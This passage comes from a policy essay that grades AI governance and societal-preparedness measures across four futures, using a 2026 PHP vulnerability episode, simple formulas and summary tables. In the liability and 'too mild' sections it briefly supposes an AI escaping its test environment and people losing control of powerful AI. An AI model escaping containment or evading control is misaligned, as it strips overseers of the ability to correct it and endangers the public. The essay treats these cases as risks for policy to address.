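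Any agreement between states needs a way to detect violations. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find large data centres, but the important part of AI development is software, and outsiders can't see whether a building contains a harmless language model or a military one. The Centre thinks serious cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act.

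Mengesha cites an experiment using games modelled on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster that strikes beyond some threshold. When they don't know where the threshold lies, their contributions collapse, even if they all understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Nobody knows which AI model would be the catastrophic one, so a treaty that requires states to stop before reaching it risks the same failure. A treaty with a fixed limit on something countable, such as chips in declared data centres, would at least let each side know what the other will do.

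If scaling continues, a treaty would be useful but slow to arrive. Lifland and colleagues suggest that American companies slow down first. To the objection that China would then win, they reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer good methods to steal. This is plausible for a rival that depends on copying, but less so for one that leads in some areas. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. If it works, it would make a later agreement easier to negotiate.

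On a true plateau, the limit itself would be unnecessary but do little harm, because there would be no breakthrough to prevent. The inspections would still cost money and intrude on companies, and governments might wrongly believe the treaty was keeping them safe while cheap models did the damage. A clause requiring a review of the treaty every few years would limit these problems.

An agreement could matter most in a transformation, but nobody could negotiate one in time once it began. The EU took three years to pass a law among states that already shared a parliament and a court, while ten generations of AI would take less than one year in the simple series. The treaty would have to exist already, with inspectors in place and an automatic rule for stopping, because a rule that needed a new vote in each country would come too late.

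If the agreement held, it would face the long-term problem of discipline, which is that forbidden models become easier to train every year. At the threefold yearly improvement cited above, training such a model would take about 59,000 times less computation after ten years, and an inspector who watched only large data centres would miss it. Progress in methods would probably slow if the largest experiments stopped, but the signatories would have to choose between limiting research as well and accepting that the treaty only delays these models. Many supporters want only a delay, and by that standard a treaty that lasted ten years would succeed.

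### All four measures after a collapse

There is little direct evidence about this future. States have broken down before, but never while most of the world depended on chips from a few factories, so the verdicts depend on which parts of the AI industry would survive.

If, for illustration, a tenth of the working chips failed every year and nobody could make replacements, about 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after 20. Large training runs would probably stop almost at once, but owners of small existing models could keep them running with parts from broken machines. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, would last as long as somebody occasionally copied the file to a new disk. Inspectors and courts need salaries, buildings and people who obey them, so they might not last through the first winter.

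Like the licence tested earlier, export controls and treaties would therefore have almost nothing to restrict and nobody to enforce them. The approach in California's vetoed SB-1047 looks especially weak here. Narayanan and colleagues found that it relied on developers being able to shut a model down completely and cloud companies being able to cut off a customer. Both are possible only for copies on computers the company controls.

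Supporters of these measures can answer most of the criticism by saying that nobody expects a licensing law to outlast the state, and that planning for collapse is a job for emergency services. But this leaves out the period just before the state ends, when a company may still have its strongest models on its servers and no longer be able to pay the guards. Developers could add a plan for this to their frameworks, saying who would seal or destroy the weights, what would trigger that step, and how an outsider could confirm it. The choice would be hard, because survivors might badly want an AI that could give medical advice or help repair a water plant. A company could keep a weaker model for those purposes and destroy only the ones that could help somebody make a weapon.

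Agreements might also make a collapse less likely, a benefit these verdicts leave out. A hotline that prevented a war over Taiwan would have done more for this future than any regulation.

### Must a measure work in every future?

Supporters of any of these measures can reply that it need not help in every future to be worth keeping, just as a smoke alarm is worth keeping even though it is useless in a flood. A treaty designed for a transformation need not help on a plateau, and a chip control designed for a race need not help after a collapse.

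The reply holds when three things are true: failing elsewhere does little harm, something else covers the other futures, and people don't mistake the measure for protection it does not give. Suppose p is the chance of the future the measure is meant for, e the chance that it works if that future comes, B the benefit when it does and C the cost in the other futures. The measure is worth having if

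p · e · B > (1 − p) · C.

With p at 5% and a measure certain to work, the benefit must be at least 19 times the cost. If the measure has only a one-in-five chance of working, the benefit must be at least 95 times the cost. Someone who thinks a transformation could kill everyone will easily accept even that ratio. Supporters of limits on AI usually argue that the benefit, B, is large and opponents that the cost, C, is large, while the stress test mostly concerns e, the chance that the measure works. A treaty with no inspectors and a licence that starts 18 months late both have a low e in the future that justifies them, and a change that raises e should appeal to people on either side.

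The grades in the table are judgements about the measures as governments and companies were proposing or using them in December 2026. "Modify" means the measure would work after a feasible change.

| Measure | Continued scaling | Capability plateau | Societal collapse | Discontinuous transformation | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds and licences | Modify | Modify | Fails | Modify | Start outside evaluation at once, cover internal use, and set a minimum wait between generations |
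| Developers' safety frameworks | Modify | Fails | Modify | Modify | Let an outside body decide when a company may resume, and plan how to seal or destroy the weights |
| Export controls on chips and models | Works if enforced | Redundant, at a continuing cost | Redundant | Modify | Pair them with limits at home, and let them expire unless renewed |
| International agreements | Modify | Redundant | Fails | Modify | Put inspectors and automatic stopping rules in place before a crisis |

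## Do measures that prepare society hold up in all four futures?

Limits on AI development cannot recall a model that people have already copied. They also fail to stop other dangers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some developers release models without safeguards, that anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from other models, and that thieves may steal models. The same skill helps attackers find software flaws and defenders repair them, so banning it would hurt both.

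Four kinds of measure start from this admission: resilience, public capacity to see what is happening, liability and insurance, and economic support. For this test, their shared aim is to keep the damage small enough for people to recover from. A measure works in a given future if it clearly reduces loss of life or livelihood there at a proportionate cost. It fails if the harm occurs and the measure does little to reduce it.

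### Resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying and assessing AI risks, looking for possible responses, carrying out the suitable ones, and measuring whether they worked. Climate planners use similar cycles, but AI changes faster, its effects may be larger, and its use sometimes leads to harm indirectly.

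On this definition, a country with warehouses full of generators is not resilient if it takes five years to notice a new danger, because the cycle has to finish before the danger changes.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute presents it as a way to deal with cyberattacks and biological threats without extraordinary state powers, such as restrictions on what companies may release. Part of its appeal is political, because people who fear AI and people who fear the government can both support measures such as better-defended hospitals.

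### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders had to run this cycle under time pressure. PHP, a free programming language, runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its core developers noticed a fault in how it handles memory. Nobody found a practical way to attack it, and the security team could not agree on a repair. One option would have broken existing software, another would have made it easier to knock websites offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed its decision process and lack of resources (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

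AI ended the delay. Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security firm Calif reported two critical flaws on 11 August, and that OpenAI and two other security companies found the same ones during audits. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run programs on somebody else's server. The Foundation wrote a fix and gave it secretly to large web hosts before releasing it publicly on 21 October, 71 days after the report.

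The secret leaked a day early when Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and one distributor released the repair early, which let attackers study the repair. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. One research team built a working attack in less than a day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution.

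The disaster did not happen. On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread break-ins. The clearest successes were 35 attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to favour the attackers.

Commentators disagree about how much credit the defence deserves. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the secret repairs probably saved many servers but that defenders were also lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, notes that a huge number of neglected websites survived too, so the strong response cannot be the whole explanation. The episode may have been neither a real emergency nor mass hysteria, the two options in the headline of Irei (2026), *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Officials were right to act on what they knew on 21 October, but the mild outcome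 is weak evidence of how well the same defence would work against a flaw that was easy to exploit.

What the episode does show is where the defence was thin. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, about 15%, ran versions too old to receive the repair. Another estimate was that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get it. Suppose a share f of systems is never repaired and the rest are repaired with a half-life of h days. The share still exposed after t days is

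u(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−t/h).

If f is 50% and h is a week, 53% of systems are still exposed after four weeks. Cutting h to a day lowers that only to 50%, while cutting f to 20% and keeping h at a week lowers it to 25%. Faster emergency work therefore reduces exposure less than finding and replacing the machines that nobody looks after.

Some operators could not start patching on the day of the release because they first had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Operators had to repeat the process within weeks, after *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw on 23 November.

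### Resilience in three of the futures

Under continued scaling, defence of this kind can keep up. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 71-day repair takes about two thirds of a doubling, so attackers' tools improve in that time but do not change in kind. The work needs steady funding, though, because AI is finding flaws faster than organisations are hiring people to fix them. Whittaker reports that the Foundation's bug reports are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same.

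Of the four futures, a capability plateau is the best for cyber defence. If the best models stop improving, they can find only so many flaws in a given program, so each repair lasts. Developers can also run the same models over new code before they release it. But abandoned machines stay vulnerable, and criminals will have cheap tools to look for them.

In a discontinuous transformation, the 71 days would be far too long. In the series used earlier, where each generation of AI takes half as long as the one before, two newer generations would arrive before a repair begun in the ninth month was finished. Defenders would need automatic updates and standing authority to disconnect a system without holding a meeting first. Secrecy would also give them less time. Four organisations found the PHP flaws independently, and Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the repair came out.

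Biological defence has a different weak point, because vaccines need trials that AI may not be able to shorten much. If several new threats could arrive at once, measures that do not depend on identifying the germ, such as filtered air and good masks, are preferable. They would also be worth their cost in an ordinary flu season, so little would be lost if AI stalls.

Continuity-of-government plans specify who may make decisions when ministers are dead or unreachable. They cost little and suit any future that still has a government. Their main danger is that an official could declare an emergency to gain the powers they grant, so those powers should end on a fixed date.

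### Seeing what is happening

Evaluation institutes test AI models on the public's behalf. Incident reporting collects accounts of what went wrong, and whistleblower protection shields employees who reveal what their company has hidden. All three need access to the facts, people able to judge them and, above all, someone with the power to act on them.

The PHP case shows why the last condition matters. In 2024, the team that maintained the language had the knowledge, but it went no further. The Foundation says its leadership would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose fix was held up by a difficult decision. Creating an AI incident register that nobody has a duty to read would repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

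Reports can also be wrong. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October and withdrew the claim two days later, according to SC Media UK. A register needs a way to correct entries, or a government may respond to events that never happened. Much of the early information came from Amazon and Cloudflare, which see attacks on their own networks, so a public body would need to have a right to such data before a crisis.

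Under continued scaling, these bodies work if they get into the companies early enough. They also work on a plateau, where they matter most for ordinary products. *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a tool the company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Reports from wards would have caught this failure, while no test of frontier models would have.

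A transformation strains them in another way, because the decisive events may take place inside one laboratory, between AI systems, with few people watching. Suppose each employee who knows about a serious breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people in the know, a report is almost certain. With ten, the chance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If good protection raised each person's chance of speaking up to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten people would do so would be 89%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real numbers would differ, but protecting each person clearly matters more when a project needs fewer people. The law could also require that some humans who can contact the regulator directly always have full access to the work.

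### Liability and insurance

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. It needs a court, a defendant the victim can identify, proof that the defendant's AI caused the harm, and enough money to pay the damages. Insurance replaces an uncertain large payment with regular small ones, and an insurer that has to cover a careless company has a reason to inspect it.

On a plateau both should do well, at least against companies. Products change slowly, so judges have years to settle who is responsible for what, and insurers can collect the claims data they need to set prices. The gap is free models with no owner who could pay damages. PHP has a similar problem, because the nonprofit that maintains it can't afford to compensate anyone. The law could instead put the duty on the organisations that use such software or models to serve customers. That would also give them a reason to pay for upkeep,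 which the PHP Foundation is now asking PHP's corporate users to do.

Continued scaling is a harder case for liability, because courts are slow. They may not rule on a model released this year until it is several generations old. Companies still learn from a late ruling what carelessness costs, so liability can shape ordinary product decisions.

It loses its force as the possible harm grows. A company with assets A cannot pay more than A, so if it risks a harm H with probability p, the expected cost it feels is

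p · min(H, A),

while society bears p · H. A company worth one trillion dollars that risks a five-trillion-dollar disaster feels a fifth of the danger. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, it feels none. The AI Futures Project's story about Agent-4, in which the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects a company racing a rival, makes the same point for a transformation.

Insurers have a related problem. They rely on many customers not having accidents at once. If n customers each have losses with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is

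σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each customer's loss has standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the average loss across 10,000 independent customers is one hundredth of σ. With a correlation of just 0.1 between customers, it is about a third of σ, some 32 times as much, and signing up more customers barely reduces it. A flaw in software that runs 70% of websites, or a fault in an AI model that thousands of companies use, would create this kind of correlated risk. Insurers will sensibly exclude such events, so private cover disappears for the cases that worry people most.

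Two changes would help. Governments could require developers to buy insurance and act as insurer of last resort in return for inspection rights. Courts or regulators could also fine companies for near misses, while the companies still exist and can pay. Fining a company whose AI escaped its test environment but did no harm might change behaviour more than the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe.

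### Lost jobs and concentrated profits

Of the four kinds of proposals, only the economic ones already come sorted by future. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collects nine ideas from economists and policy experts and groups them by the size of the shock they suit.

| Size of the shock | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly any | Grants to employers for training; tax relief for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power lines |
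| Moderate, with falling wages and job losses for many | Aid for displaced workers, modelled on American help for people who lose jobs to trade; taxes on computing power or on AI output |
| Fast, with dramatic job losses and rising inequality | Public wealth funds that own stakes in AI; value-added taxes; a low tax on business wealth |

Anthropic does not endorse all nine, and it has interests on both sides, since taxes on AI output would cut its revenue and faster permits would help it build. Faster permits may not belong in the top row. If AI plateaued and cheap models ran on office computers, some of the data centres might stand half empty, though the power lines would still be useful.

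Aid for displaced workers shows how much the size of a programme matters. One proposal in the collection would start at about $700 million a year. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would put another 8.5 million people out of work, and $700 million would give each of them about $82. Giving each $10,000 would cost $85 billion. The proposal includes a way to expand the programme as job losses grow, without which it would fail in any serious shock.

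By June 2026 Anthropic (2026) had turned the sorting into something closer to an adaptive plan. Its Economic Policy Framework sets three tiers by unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. At the first tier, the government would open investment accounts for citizens and offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At the second, unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, without a vote in Congress, and rules applied equally to all firms would slow the replacement of workers. Anthropic names only candidate measures for the third, such as a universal basic income and new taxes on capital or AI use. Brookings describes Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish such a framework, in a year when politicians and scholars were proposing many of the same tools.

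The framework is most useful where it deals with administrative systems. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment benefits on old computer systems that took months to apply emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars wrongly. Even a generous programme would fail in a fast future if it ran on such systems. Anthropic therefore asks for better statistics, a small government unit to watch for early signs, and payment systems that can cope with such a future.

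It also admits that a good measure in one tier can do harm in another. Support that ties income to having a job makes sense in a temporary shock, but it could get in the way if most people's income had to come from elsewhere. Tax credits for companies that keep their workers seem to be an example. Retraining may be the best measure on a plateau, because the new job will probably still exist when the course ends, but in a transformation that job may be gone.

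Even so, the three tiers differ only in the size of one quantity. Unemployment could reach 10% because of an AI boom that increases government revenue or a war that drains it, and both would set off the same trigger. Anthropic recognizes this when it says that a fiscal crisis would call for different tools. Its September 2026 economic scenarios cannot fill this gap because, according to Fortune (2026), the interactive tool leaves out policy responses, financial market disruption and possible catastrophes.

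Whether measures against concentrated profits work depends on where the profits are. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic cites, suggest taxing AI output while people are still the main consumers, and taxing computing hardware if AI systems become large consumers. The first tax would be hard to collect in full on a plateau, because nobody can easily count what a free model produces on a private computer. The second suits a transformation, provided the hardware is in a country that can tax it. A public wealth fund has to buy its shares before their price rises sharply, while the transformation still looks unlikely. If the transformation never comes, the fund will still own shares in ordinary companies, so the regret is modest.

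### What works without power or trade?

A collapse removes the supports that most of these measures depend on. The table gives a judgment of what would remain of each measure if AI services, electricity or long-distance trade stopped.

| Measure | No AI services | No electricity | No trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised manual procedures and paper records | Works | Works | Works |
| Stored medicine, masks, fuel and seed | Works | Partly, since some medicine needs cooling | Until the stock runs out |
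| Software repairs | Slower | Of no use | Hard to distribute |
| Evaluation institutes and incident registers | Work | Mostly stop | Little left to evaluate |
| Courts and insurance | Work | Courts on paper only | Insurers fail |
| Cash payments | Work | Banknotes only | Money buys little |

The top row deserves more attention than it gets in AI policy. When Japanese banks switched off services in October, they relied on customers being able to manage without those services for a while. This kind of resilience shrinks as an organisation hands more work to AI and lets go of the people who know how to do it by hand. A collapse after ten years of continued scaling would therefore be worse than the same collapse today. A hospital that runs one day a year without its network, and learns what goes wrong, is better prepared for that future and for another incident like PHP.

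Stocks last longer if somebody plans how to use less. If a hospital decides beforehand to power only its operating theatres and refrigerators, and those use a tenth of its normal fuel, a 90-day supply lasts 900 days, or almost two and a half years.

Over a longer period, the aim changes from getting through the emergency to rebuilding. In the futures that Bostrom calls recurrent collapse, one way to speed up recovery is to keep copies of knowledge and materials elsewhere. In 2015, scientists who had lost access to their seed collection near Aleppo during Syria's civil war withdrew duplicates from the Svalbard vault in Norway and regrew them in Lebanon and Morocco. But only one institution was recovering, and it could rely on a functioning world to fly the seeds out. After a global breakdown, the copies would have to be within reach on foot or by cart, which favours many modest stores over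 one excellent vault.

Almost nobody would stockpile food, fuel and paper records for AI policy alone, but these stores serve the same purpose after a pandemic or a war. The AI budget therefore needs to pay only for what others would forget, such as printed instructions for plants that AI now runs.

### Too mild to matter?

A measure can pass in every future because it is too mild for anyone to object to. Bensinger, who works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several colleagues believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would probably cause human extinction. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they hold out hope for "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". If they are right, generators, unemployment benefits and courts would not prevent extinction in the one future that threatens it, yet a test that rewards acceptable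 results in every future will steer governments towards such measures.

The objection is strong, and it reveals a problem with the archetype. "Discontinuous transformation" covers both a world in which people keep control of AI while everything else is in upheaval and one in which they lose it. Most of these measures can help if people keep control, but none can if they lose it. Testers should score the two cases separately, because an average would hide the measures' failure when control is lost.

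Vagueness is easier to fix. No event could show that "improve national preparedness" had failed, so it passes any test. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome, tracing the causes that might lead to the shock, and then designing a measurement. An inspector could disprove a specific claim such as "Emergency wards can treat patients for two weeks without a network connection."

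Supporters of the mild measures reply that these measures buy time and work alongside stronger ones. Anthropic says each tier of its economic plan "buys time", and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the plan alongside a framework that would let the government block dangerous deployments. The reply can be right, but only under conditions that supporters seldom state.

The time has to be of the right kind. Longer unemployment benefits give a family more months to find work and do not delay a dangerous AI by a day. Suppose a strong measure, such as a verified treaty, will be ready at time S, the danger arrives at time D, and a mild measure postpones the danger by b. The mild measure makes the difference only if

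D < S ≤ D + b.

If the treaty takes five years and the danger arrives in four, b has to be at least a year. Better security against model theft might provide some of that year. Public capacity can also help, because early evidence of danger may bring S forward. For that reason, evaluation institutes and whistleblowers seem more likely to gain useful time than most of the other measures.

The extra time also helps only if somebody uses it, and a legislature that has just passed a resilience programme may feel that it has dealt with AI. Suppose the chance of adopting the strong measure in time was 20%. If the milder law raises it to 30% by building expertise, the reply succeeds. If the law lowers it to 10% by removing the sense of urgency, the reply fails, because the programme protects society in three futures but leaves it worse off in the fourth. There is no good evidence on which effect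 is larger. A sensible precaution is to pass both measures in one law, or to give the strong measure its own date and budget so that it cannot quietly lapse.

Kapoor and colleagues would reject the premise. If human institutions set the pace of change, powerful AI will reach the world through channels that people can watch and defend, which makes resilience the main defence instead of a supplement. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how likely AI is to escape those channels, and that depends on the same question about how the system works that divides the forecasters.

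The grades below are judgements about the measures as they stood in late 2026, not findings. The grades in the last futures column assume that people keep control of the most powerful AI. If they lose it, every measure fails.

| Measure | Continued scaling | Capability plateau | Societal collapse | Discontinuous transformation | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Works if funded | Works | Modify | Modify | Replace systems that nobody maintains, and practise working without AI or networks |
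| Public capacity to see what is happening | Modify | Works | Fails | Modify | Give one body access before release and a duty to act on warnings; protect whistleblowers |
| Liability and insurance | Modify | Works, except for models without an owner | Fails | Fails | Compulsory cover with a public backstop, and charges for near misses |
| Support for displaced workers | Modify | Works | Fails | Modify | Automatic triggers and payment systems that can expand quickly |
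| Taxes and public stakes in AI profits | Works | Modify | Redundant | Modify | Buy stakes early, and be ready to tax hardware instead of output |
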